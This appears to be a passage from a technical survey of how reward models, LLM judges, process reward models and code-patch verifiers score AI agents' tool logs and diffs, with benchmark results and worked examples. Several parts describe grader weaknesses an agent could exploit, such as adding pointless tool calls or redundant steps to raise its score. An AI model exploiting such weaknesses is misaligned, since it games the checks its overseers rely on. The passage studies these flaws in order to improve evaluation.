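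Averages hide large differences between families. On safety, all six scalar graders scored between 49% and 59%, and with only 51 pairs, none of these results is clearly different from guessing. A learned preference for longer answers may partly explain these scores, since the unsafe run is usually longer. General judges ranged from 41% to 85%. The labelling panel used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and models closely related to those two lead on safety and on irrelevant tools, so similarity to the panel may have helped them a little. No such benefit appeared on hard multi-turn planning, where both scored below 50%.

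Error recovery is the only family where a scalar grader came first. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 75.35%, and the best general judge scored 74.93%. Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar graders can use explicit signals such as error messages but have more trouble with the implicit logic of a plan. This is plausible, but the other five scalar graders scored only 49% to 70% on the same pairs, so scalar graders aren't generally strong at judging error recovery.

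An accuracy of 70% is still useful for selection. When Wang and colleagues had graders pick the best of four runs on a separate function-calling benchmark, Qwen-Plus raised the agent's score from 48.71 to 55.14. A perfect selector would have reached 61.47. The Skywork grader reached 52.13, and the weakest judge was no better than random choice.

### Four recurring mistakes

Wang and colleagues found four patterns in the judges' errors. They don't report how common each one is.

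On safety tasks, judges often preferred an agent that declined because it lacked a tool over one that declined because the request was harmful. They also tended not to penalize a harmful last step that followed many helpful ones. In one pair, a hospital worker gets ordinary technical help for a long time, then asks for a script to disable a badge check on the hospital's kiosks. One agent refuses and suggests requesting an emergency exception. The other writes the script, and a judge that forms an overall impression can miss this because the agent's earlier work was good.

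In planning tasks, judges missed changes to the constraints. If the booking agent's user moved the meeting from 12 to 14 March halfway through, a run that booked the 12th might still get a high score. The calls all succeed, so a judge has to take the later message into account to detect that they are wrong.

When no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that called one anyway to an agent that answered directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent could therefore raise its reward by adding pointless calls. Judges also gave credit for retries that could not work, like the repeated image request in the drawing example. Both mistakes look like the shortcuts that graders learn from chat data, except that here the judges seem to treat visible activity, rather than length, as the sign of a good answer.

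Judges that read screenshots can also misread them. *CUARewardBench* attributed 30% of the 53 judge errors it classified to such misreadings and 36% to reasoning.

### Long runs

Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders fell below 50%. Pairwise judges had the steepest fall, while scalar graders declined more smoothly, probably because a pairwise judge has to read both runs in one prompt. If each run is 17,000 tokens, a pairwise judge reads about 34,000 tokens at once, while a scalar grader reads only 17,000. The pairwise judge must also avoid confusing two runs that use the same tools and make similar calls.

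The far end of this curve is probably based on very few pairs. The longest run has 29,622 tokens, so only a prompt with two runs can exceed 32,000 tokens. The average run has between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens, depending on the group.

Counting turns instead of tokens gives almost the opposite result:

| Turns | General and generative judges | Scalar graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
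| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Here the scalar graders do worst on the longest runs, and the gap widens to 13.8 points. The two measures can give different results because one tool output may contain more text than thirty short messages. Perhaps the amount of text hurts pairwise judges most, while scalar graders fail to follow a situation that changes many times. This is only a guess, because the mix of tasks also changes with the number of turns.

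Long inputs also cause trouble outside agent logs. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, mostly long documents with questions or summaries. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 74.9% at 4,000 tokens to 36.5% at 128,000. Gemma 2 with 27 billion scored 44% at the shortest length and 0% from 16,000 tokens on. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of zero means that the judge no longer gave usable verdicts. On long inputs, judges often broke the required answer format and sometimes gave reasons that contradicted their verdict. Part of the drop may therefore be a formatting failure, which is much easier to fix than poor judgment.

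Two other models improved with length. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61.4% to 80.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 57.9% to 80.9%. The mix of tasks is a more likely explanation than length itself. Questions about a single document make up 4% of the shortest items in the benchmark and 45% of the longest, so differences in scores across lengths also reflect differences in tasks, both for the models that improved and for those that declined. The results do show that a model can still judge fairly accurately at 128,000 tokens. The two scalar graders in the study were already fairly accurate, and training on long inputs added only about two points.

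Developers have since replaced most of the general models in these studies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Lù and colleagues tested, and the more recent GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Today's judges probably do better on all of these benchmarks, but it's hard to tell by how much because the newer studies use different tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers computer-use runs with hundreds of steps, uses a judge that reads an entire run in a single request. This suggests that the best models can now handle long inputs, though that judge follows progress on subgoals step by step rather than comparing two runs.

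### The same run in different renderings

We can learn little about the effect of format from these accuracy figures, because nearly all of them come from one rendering per run. Wang and colleagues gave every grader the same text so that differences in score would reflect how well each one judged the runs. With only one rendering, a low score could come from the JSON, the length, the subject or the difficulty of the task. QRM-Gemma, for instance, may have scored 52.78% because it can't judge plans, or because its chat template handles tool messages badly.

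In one experiment, Lù and colleagues varied how they presented the final web page to GPT-4o mini. They gave it the agent's reasoning and actions, along with a screenshot of the page, its accessibility tree (a text outline originally meant for screen readers), both, or neither.

| Final page shown as | Success: precision | Success: recall | Repetition: precision | Repetition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
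| Screenshot and tree | 62.1 | 81.7 | 92.5 | 16.8 |
| Tree only | 61.5 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| Screenshot only | 64.5 | 78.3 | 92.3 | 18.5 |
| Not shown | 60.7 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 59.1 |

The rendering modestly affected the judge's verdicts on success. The judge was more generous with the tree and slightly stricter with the screenshot. Providing both gave lower precision than the screenshot alone.

The effect on spotting repetition was much larger. The judge caught 59% of the runs in which the agent kept repeating itself when it didn't see the final page, but only 18.5% when it saw a screenshot of it. The sequence of actions reveals the repetition, and the judge had that sequence in every version, so the drop must come from how it used the evidence. It became more reluctant to report repetition, which also explains the higher precision. This isn't a pure test of format, because a screenshot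 adds information, but extra information shouldn't make a judge miss repetition it could detect before.

*BabelJudge* comes with software for a closer test. It can print a run as a compact list of calls or as a full trace with the agent's thoughts. It can also damage a correct run in nine ways, including changing an argument, inventing a tool, corrupting a result and cutting the run at the midpoint. Another of the nine adds redundant steps, which makes the worse run longer and directly tests for the preference for needless activity. The original run is better by construction, so the test needs no human labels. But the paper reports results only for text answers, from a single 7-billion-parameter judge. The two formats also differ in content. In the weather example, only the full trace mentions a 30% chance of rain.

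Plan-RewardBench's public logs would allow a cleaner comparison. A script could rewrite every tool call and output as a numbered English sentence, keeping the same values in the same order. If 15% of the 1,171 verdicts then changed, McNemar's test would detect an accuracy drop as small as 2.3 points.

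## Scoring the steps of work that is not mathematics

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a run. Unlike a verdict on the whole run, it could show where the run went wrong, such as the call that booked the wrong date. It could also help an agent choose between two actions before taking either. But PRMs depend on format even more than other graders do, because they have to learn what a step is, where it ends and what a wrong one looks like. Most PRMs learned this from written mathematics.

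*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for scoring individual steps. The team trained a version of GPT-4 to write solutions to mathematics problems with one step per line, so that a program could separate the steps. People then labelled about 800,000 of these steps as positive, negative or neutral. Later teams often replaced the human labels with automatic ones. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes several such methods, many of them also for mathematics.

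A wrong step in a tool log can look flawless, unlike one in a written solution, which usually contains a slip in arithmetic or logic. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as wrong if the agent misreads a tool's output, breaks a policy or repeats a failed call without changing its approach. It labels a step neutral if a valid address returns a "page not found" error, because the agent isn't at fault.

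### Where a step ends

Suppose the booking agent gets its request for 12 March and produces this log:

```
find_rooms(date="2026-03-12")         -> rooms 2, 4
book_room(room=2, date="2026-03-12")  -> error: just taken
book_room(room=4, date="2026-03-12")  -> ok
send_reply("Room 4 is booked for 12 March.")
```

In another run, the agent makes the same search, books room 4 for 21 March, gets an "ok" and reports success. A PRM could score each call before its output arrives, each call together with its output, or the whole turn (everything the agent does before it returns control to the user). The table uses invented scores from a PRM that lowers a step's score for an error message and raises it for an "ok".

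| Unit | Correct run: step scores | Minimum | Product | Wrong-date run: step scores | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call alone | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Call with output | 0.95, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.95, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Whole turn | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Scoring calls with their outputs reverses the ranking of the runs, because the correct run contains the only error message. Scoring calls alone avoids this problem here, but it would miss a problem that appears only in the last output. Scoring the whole turn ranks the runs correctly but no longer shows which call was wrong, which was the reason for using a process reward model (PRM).

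The method of combining the scores also matters. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct, but the product penalizes long runs. If the agent in the correct run made twelve more harmless searches, each scoring 0.95, the call-alone product would fall from 0.81 to 0.44, just below the wrong-date run's product, while the minimum would stay at 0.95.

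One misjudged step is enough to make the minimum step score wrong, and a long run has more chances for that to happen. If a process reward model wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in 40% of flawless ten-step runs and 87% of flawless forty-step runs. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of compounding in theory and in experiments. It also found that the minimum, the product, the mean and the last step's score gave nearly the same results. But its solutions were all written reasoning, split into steps at blank lines, so this may not hold for tool logs.

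On agent runs, however, Fan and colleagues found that the two ways of scoring an attempt gave different results. They had five models label the steps of eight attempts at each question. For all five, picking an attempt by its share of good steps worked better than picking by the number of good steps. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the share gave 45.3% correct answers and the number gave 37.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 questions, so the gap would be about four questions.

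The share of correct steps can also be misleading. Among the five agents in the benchmark, the smallest had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before making more mistakes.

Fan and colleagues treat each message from the agent as a step and use the tool outputs only as context. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps and agreed on 89.1% of them. When a step is wrong, later steps that depend on it are also labelled wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In mathematics, training usually stops at the first error. An agent that books the 21st by mistake, notices, cancels and rebooks has done its job, but a process reward model trained only up to the first error would never learn to give credit for the recovery. Scoring the whole attempt by its lowest step score has the same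 drawback, because the mistaken booking still sets the score after the agent has fixed it.

The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues prompted as judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and located the first error, or its absence, in 65.8% of runs. Calling every step correct would already give a step accuracy of roughly 60%. On the runs from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the same strategy would score about 77%, and most of the 20 judges did worse. The two judges that they examined closely called steps correct too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps. The value of a search, for instance, often becomes clear only when the agent uses the result or ignores it.

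### ToolPRMBench

Testing single decisions avoids the problem of combining scores. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such cases. Each includes the history of a run up to some point, the tool descriptions and two possible next actions, one correct and one wrong.

Li and colleagues took tasks from four existing benchmarks and collected wrong actions in two ways. In offline sampling, a model reads part of a reference run and proposes the next action. If its tool or key arguments differ from the reference, its proposal becomes the wrong action. In online sampling, which they used for BFCL and ToolSandbox, a model attempts the whole task. If it fails, another language model identifies the first wrong step and writes a corrected version, which becomes the correct action.

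Either method can produce bad labels, for instance when the reference run isn't the only valid solution. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 vote on whether the action labeled correct was actually better. They kept cases with three yes votes, dropped those with three no votes and had people check some of the rest. People agreed with the outcome in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

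The table shows the percentage of cases in which a grader chose the correct action. The average weights the four sources equally.

| Grader | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B (web PRM) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
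| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (mathematics PRM) | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (mathematics PRM) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Llemma 7B (mathematics PRM) | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The PRMs for mathematics and web navigation averaged 49% to 53%, about the same as guessing, but their errors weren't all random. Qwen2.5-Math was right on 69.4% of the ToolTalk cases and only 29.7% of the GTA cases, so something in the GTA cases must have made it favor the wrong action. Web-Shepherd's result suggests that training on agents' actions isn't enough if those agents used web pages instead of these tools.

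Li and colleagues also trained three PRMs based on Qwen3-4B. ToolPRM-Base learned from labelled examples to name the better action. ToolPRM-CoT learned to write a short explanation first, copying the style of a larger model. ToolPRM-GRPO was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several explanations and choices for each case and received a reward of 1 for each correct choice. ToolPRM-GRPO had the highest average, ahead of much larger commercial models.

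The training cases came only from BFCL and ToolSandbox, so GTA and ToolTalk test the PRMs on unfamiliar tools. Supervised training made the model worse at judging these tools. Compared with the untrained Qwen3-4B, accuracy on those two sources fell by 20.4% for ToolPRM-Base and 13.6% for ToolPRM-CoT, while ToolPRM-GRPO, trained with reinforcement learning, gained 21.8%. Reinforcement learning may have avoided the drop because it didn't tie the model to fixed explanations, but this is one experiment with one small model.

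ToolPRM-GRPO's first place is less secure. Li and colleagues ensured that no user instruction appeared in both training and test data, but the BFCL and ToolSandbox test cases share their tools, layout and method of construction with the training cases. Without BFCL, ToolPRM-GRPO averages 76.0%, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reach about 85%.

The BFCL scores are strange because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had voted on the labels, yet GPT-5 got only 44.1% and the other two commercial judges also scored below 50%. Some cases are tricky. In one, the user wants files copied into a backup folder, but the copy tool only works within the current directory. The correct action is to change directory first, and a judge that overlooks this limit will prefer the action that copies the files right away.

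Some labels may also be wrong, or ToolPRM-GRPO may have learned to recognize corrections written by the annotating model. The ToolSandbox results are some evidence against the second explanation, because those cases also contain such corrections and ToolPRM-GRPO scored only 70.0% on them. Someone should read the BFCL cases before relying on the overall ranking.

Accuracy on the benchmark seems to predict how useful a grader is. When Li and colleagues used various graders for best-of-8 selection on GTA and BFCL, graders with higher accuracy brought larger gains, and those below 50% often made the agent worse. A mathematics PRM could therefore harm a tool-using agent's performance.

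### Added steps and changed order

PRMs can be sensitive to the layout of steps even within mathematics. *EST-PRM* tests this on 4,687 written solutions, about half of which contain a deliberate error, with three changes that shouldn't affect correctness. The first adds steps that restate earlier results. The second swaps steps that don't depend on each other, such as computing a = 2·3 and b = 5 − 1 before adding them. The third inserts words like "clearly" and "by definition". People judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, and *EST-PRM* removed such cases.

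The measure is the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness. The table shows how far it fell.

| Grader | Original correlation | Drop with added steps | Drop with reordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Skywork-o1 PRM 8B | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM 7B | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 |
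| Llama 3 8B, prompted as a critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Math-Shepherd and the Skywork model were most sensitive to order, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models were most sensitive to added steps. Confident wording had little effect. A fifth PRM had a correlation of only 0.100 to begin with, so its stability means little. The prompted critic was much more stable than the PRMs, although on the original solutions it was slightly less accurate than the four PRMs in the table.

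With added steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised the score of 47.6% of solutions by more than a tenth. This is partly simple arithmetic, because *EST-PRM* scores every solution by the mean over its steps. If a solution has k steps and someone adds m more, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

The wrong-date booking run has three steps with a mean score of 0.78. Adding six needless status checks that score 0.95 each would raise the mean to 0.89. If the run's score is instead the minimum or the product of its step scores, an extra step can't raise it unless that step also raises the scores of later steps.

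Such changes are hard to detect. The best of three simple defences took the lower of the PRM's score and a critic's, and flagged a solution if that was still well above the PRM's score for the unchanged solution. For Math-Shepherd, it caught 19% of the solutions with added steps and 34% of the reordered ones, with false alarms on 5% to 6%. A developer wouldn't normally have the unchanged solution to compare against.

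Tool logs contain many repeated status messages, and agents often make independent calls in an arbitrary order, so the same weaknesses could affect how PRMs score agents' steps. We can't tell how much from these results, because all the solutions were mathematical. But the bias towards superficial features also appears outside mathematics. *CoLD* (2025), a method for removing length bias from PRMs, also improved accuracy in subjects such as economics, biology and philosophy.

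### From mathematics to other subjects

Some mathematics PRMs do work on other subjects. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to choose the best of 100 solutions to each of 60 chemistry and 45 physics questions from recent exams. Its choices were correct on 80.0% of the chemistry questions, against 71.7% for majority voting, and on 86.7% of the physics questions, against 82.2%. These leads are only five questions and two, but the PRM also beat majority voting in mathematics.

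*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary majority vote among 16 solutions with a vote weighted by PRM score, using about 150 questions in each of 14 subjects. Weighting by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but only 0.2 to 0.4 in biology, law, history and philosophy. The benefit was mostly in subjects where solutions involve calculation.

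Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared graders trained with step labels for mathematics only with graders trained just on final results. Step labels helped consistently in mathematics. On programming tasks they helped the 9-billion-parameter grader but not the 32-billion one, and on graduate-level science questions they helped only the 32-billion one.

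Training on the new subjects helps, but it may not make step scores better than a single score for the whole solution. A PRM that Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 subjects beat majority voting in law by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Lee and colleagues then trained both kinds of scalar grader on those subjects, and the PRM did no better than the grader that judged only the outcome. A generative critic that checked each step did worse than one that judged the solution as a whole. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the greater length of the solutions and to errors in the step labels, which came from a language model. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample of these labels by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions were labeled correctly.

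None of this shows that a mathematics PRM can score a tool log, because a new format is a much bigger change than a new subject in the same format. A chemistry solution is still prose written by a language model, with the steps on separate lines and the answer at the end. Its step boundaries match those in the PRM's training data, and many of its errors are similar to the ones there. In a tool log, the boundaries are different, text from other programs comes between the agent's actions, and a well-formed call can be wrong because of something the user said twenty messages earlier.

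The near-chance scores on ToolPRMBench fit this view but don't prove it, because tool use also differs from mathematics in subject matter and in the kinds of errors. Scoring the same logs again in a different format would show how much of the problem is due to format.

### Scores that are too high

Even if a PRM ranks steps well, its scores may be too high. Many PRMs learn from automatic labels that record how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. The score is then an estimate of the chance of success, which depends on who does the continuing. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

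r − q_new = (r − q_train) + (q_train − q_new)

Here r is the PRM's score, q_train is the true chance of success for the model that produced the labels, and q_new is the chance for the model now doing the work. If r = 0.85, q_train = 0.80 and q_new = 0.50, the score is 0.35 too high for the new model. Of that, 0.05 is the PRM's error in estimating q_train, and the other 0.30 arises because the new model is weaker.

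Qiao and colleagues tested step scores on problems that combine text and images. When the original model continued the solutions, errors in the scores averaged about zero on familiar problems and were substantially larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker model continued them, the scores were too high on familiar problems and even more so on unfamiliar ones. The study didn't test tool logs, but a developer who lets an agent proceed whenever a step scores above 0.8 should expect a similar problem. A threshold that works on written solutions could let through many more bad steps in a log, and some of those, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

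## Judging code diffs

Unlike tool logs, which usually contain far more than a grader needs, code diffs tend to contain too little. A diff normally shows only three unchanged lines on either side of a change. It leaves out the rest of the file, the functions elsewhere that call the changed code, the libraries the code depends on, and what happens when the program runs. A human reviewer can look these up in the project's repository, but many graders receive only the diff and a description of the problem.

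Suppose users complain that the booking system silently ignores mistyped dates. An agent submits this patch, as programmers call a proposed change:

```
--- a/rooms/dates.py
+++ b/rooms/dates.py
@@ -14,4 +14,4 @@ def parse_day(text):
     try:
         return date.fromisoformat(text)
     except ValueError:
-        return None
+        raise BadDate(text)
```

The function used to return an empty value, `None`, for text that it couldn't read. Now it raises an error, which the booking form can show to the user. That looks right, but the search page, in another file, contains this line:

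```
day = parse_day(text) or date.today()
```

When a user left the date box blank, `parse_day` returned `None` and the page showed today's rooms. With the patch, the page crashes.

No grader can tell from the diff alone that the patch causes a crash in the search page. The same patch would be correct in a repository without that page, so identical inputs can have opposite labels. A developer can test whether the diff format also causes errors by adding the line from the search page to both the diff and an English prose version of the patch. If the grader catches the crash only in the prose version, it has a problem with the format. If it catches the crash in both, it only lacked information.

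Diffs often leave out needed context, though most problems are at least partly visible in the changed lines. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) sorted 350 pull requests (changes that people review before adding them to a project) by where the evidence for the reviewers' complaints was. The evidence was in the changed lines for 66%, elsewhere in the same file for 21% and in other files for 12%. The sorting relied on where reviewers attached their comments, so the 66% probably includes some problems that a reader of the diff alone would miss.

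Eight models that read the diff with a short summary found only 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. They did worse with more context, although the prompt grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. Kumar blames diluted attention, but 500 extra tokens seem too few to explain the drop. The choice of context probably matters more than its length. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that a model given poorly matched snippets did about as well as it had without them, reliably catching only problems such as spelling errors. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding neighbouring code and similar past changes raised the main score by 3.76 points. These studies asked models to write review comments, which is harder than deciding whether a patch works.

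### R4P

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, trained a generative critic, R4P, to decide whether a patch fixes a problem without running any code. Their test set came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. They took 1,340 patches, written by four agents for 335 of the problems. They left out patches that were empty or changed only comments or tests, because a grader could reject those without understanding the code. Half of the remaining patches pass the tests, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

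R4P reads the problem and four patches together, reasons in writing and lists the correct patches, which may be all of them or none. During reinforcement learning, its reward was the share of the four patches that it labelled correctly. Random guessing would earn the full reward half the time with a single patch, but only one time in 16 with four. The training patches came from a Claude model that made six attempts at each of 2,438 other problems.

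| Model | Patches judged correctly (%) | Groups with all four correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 31.9 |
| R4P (32B) | 72.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 17.3 |
| R4P's base model, untrained | 61.9 | 18.5 |
| The same, one patch at a time | 55.9 | – |

Judging in groups raised the untrained model's accuracy by 6.0 points, and training added another 10.3. Grouping helps partly because each patch shows some code that the others leave out. If another patch for the booking system had edited the search page, the grader would have seen the line that crashes. Small differences between similar patches are also easier to see side by side. R4P's accuracy approached 90% when the four patches were either very alike or very different.

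This advantage disappears when an agent submits only one patch. R4P then fills the other three places with empty patches to match the format it was trained on, and the 72.2% figure doesn't apply to that case.

R4P also makes mistakes about code that it can see. To fix one problem in the web framework Django, a patch had to adapt a request handler before passing it on. A faulty patch did this in the reverse order, but R4P wrote that the order was right and accepted the patch. More context wouldn't have corrected this mistake. Misleading comments can also fool graders of code, as in reWordBench.

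Xu and colleagues tested general reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch for the same problem. R4P, which was trained on patches, chose correctly in 69.8% of the pairs, slightly more often than the best general model. That general model still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it evidently got something useful from the diffs, even though the prompt presented the patches as answers from two assistants and mentioned helpfulness and creativity as criteria. Pairs weren't R4P's usual format either, so the comparison doesn't show how much its training on patches helps in its usual format.

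### When the scaffold changes

Most agents' patches have the same diff format, but their trajectories vary by scaffold. Each scaffold has its own tool names, markers for calls and outputs, and routine, such as running tests before submitting. Several earlier verifiers (graders that predict whether a patch is correct) read the trajectory and were trained on particular agents' runs.

On the 1,340 patches from four agents, R4P clearly outperformed these verifiers. Xu and colleagues then compared them on runs by another agent, DeepSWE. The verifier trained on DeepSWE's runs was about as good as R4P, which didn't read the runs. Other verifiers, which had worked well on a simpler agent's runs, did worse on DeepSWE's.

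This is a format shift between scaffolds, but format is probably not the only thing that changes. Different agents also make different mistakes and produce runs of different lengths, and some of these verifiers accept only 32,000 tokens. Reformatting one agent's runs with another's tool names and markers would isolate the effect of layout.

R4P was trained only on patches from the OpenHands scaffold. It scored 72.8% and 74.0% on two OpenHands agents, and 66.9% and 75.2% on two agents that used a different scaffold, SWE-agent. Its scores were not consistently lower with SWE-agent, as expected of a grader that ignores the trajectory.

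### SWE-RM, and why good selection isn't enough

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, kept the trajectory in the grader's input and broadened the training data instead. They collected more than 400,000 runs by three models in two scaffolds, labelled them by test results, and kept about 100,000 from roughly 170 repositories. The grader takes the whole run and the final patch as input and outputs "yes" or "no". Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

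The grader worked much better with a longer context. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the runs by a strong coding model. When the grader picked the best of 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 67.4% of SWE-bench Verified, hardly more than the 67.0% it solved with one attempt. With 256,000 tokens, the grader could score every run, and the model solved 74.4%. With the final version of the grader, the model reached 74.6%, and a smaller model rose from 51.6% to 62.0%.

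However, selection uses only the top score, while reinforcement learning uses every score. Shum and colleagues trained two early graders that were about equally good at selection, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

In a hypothetical example, graders P and Q score four attempts at one problem. Many training methods subtract the problem's average score from each attempt's score, then make attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

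| Attempt | Passes the tests | P's score | P minus average | Q's score | Q minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 4 | no | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Both graders select attempt 1. But Q also discourages a correct attempt and encourages a wrong one.

Shum and colleagues therefore report two more measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 1 for P and 0.5 for Q. Expected calibration error measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. It sorts n runs into ten bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct runs:

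ECE = sum over bins of (n_bin / n) × | share correct − average score |

If the runs in one bin have an average score of 0.9 but only 60% are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.3. A grader trained on 500 runs had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481, about seven times that of a grader trained on 100,000 runs.

The two early graders differed by 0.095 in AUC, and the better one had about a third of the other's calibration error. They also had different training data, so we can't tell which difference caused training to collapse. If a grader's scores are all too high by the same amount, subtracting the average score removes the error. How a grader ranks attempts at the same problem may therefore matter more than its calibration in this kind of training.

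SWE-RM worked best in training when combined with tests. A run that passed the tests earned 1 plus SWE-RM's score, and a finished run that failed earned only the score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, passing runs ranked above failing ones, and the score separated runs with the same test result. The resulting agent solved 54.8% of the problems, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the agent improved faster at first but fell behind later. An agent trained with a poor grader, which had been trained on 5,000 runs, solved only 21.0% of a set of problems in other programming languages, compared with 33.0% for SWE-RM alone and 33.3% for tests alone.

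### Reading the repository first

An agent's run may contain the missing context if the agent happened to open the right files. Some newer verifiers search the repository themselves before judging but don't run its code.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two Django patches meant to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. One used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and the other calculated the remainder after dividing by 100. For the year 476, both seem to give "76". But the module defines its own `format` function, which expects a full date, so the first patch crashes. A verifier that reasoned freely assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, while one that had to support each claim with evidence searched the file and found the module's definition.

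In the main experiment, the verifier decided whether each of 200 patches, half of them correct, would give the same test results as a reference patch known to work. It could read the new tests but not run them. In a single call without access to the repository, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86.0% of the time. Adding the full text of the changed files raised these figures to 82.0% and 87.5%.

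In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the repository once per problem and writes a weighted checklist. Another model then marks each patch against the checklist, and the score is the weighted share of items that the patch satisfies. The method needs no reference patch. Checklists written without access to the repository are vaguer. For example, one such item mentions the file "that contains HTML generation logic", while the version written with access names the class and the file.

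*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares each patch with a reference. It generates two to four questions, such as whether the change could break other parts of the repository, and sends a separate agent to answer each one. A 9-billion-parameter model then scores the patch.

| Verifier | Measure | Without searching the repository | After searching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Code Reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 | accuracy (%) | 80.0 | 84.5; 91.5 with a template |
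| Agentic Code Reasoning, Opus 4.5 | accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 87.0; 93.0 with a template |
| Agentic Rubrics, Qwen3-32B's patches | problems solved, best of 16 (%) | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| Agentic Rubrics, Qwen3-Coder's patches | problems solved, best of 16 (%) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| Dockerless | AUC × 100 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

Access to the repository alone raised Opus's accuracy by only one percentage point, or two patches out of 200. The template, which made the model state its premises and trace each test before concluding, added another six points. Ugare and Chandra didn't try the template without the repository on this task, so some of those six points may come from more careful reasoning about the patch itself. Using the template with the repository also takes about 38 steps per patch instead of one call.

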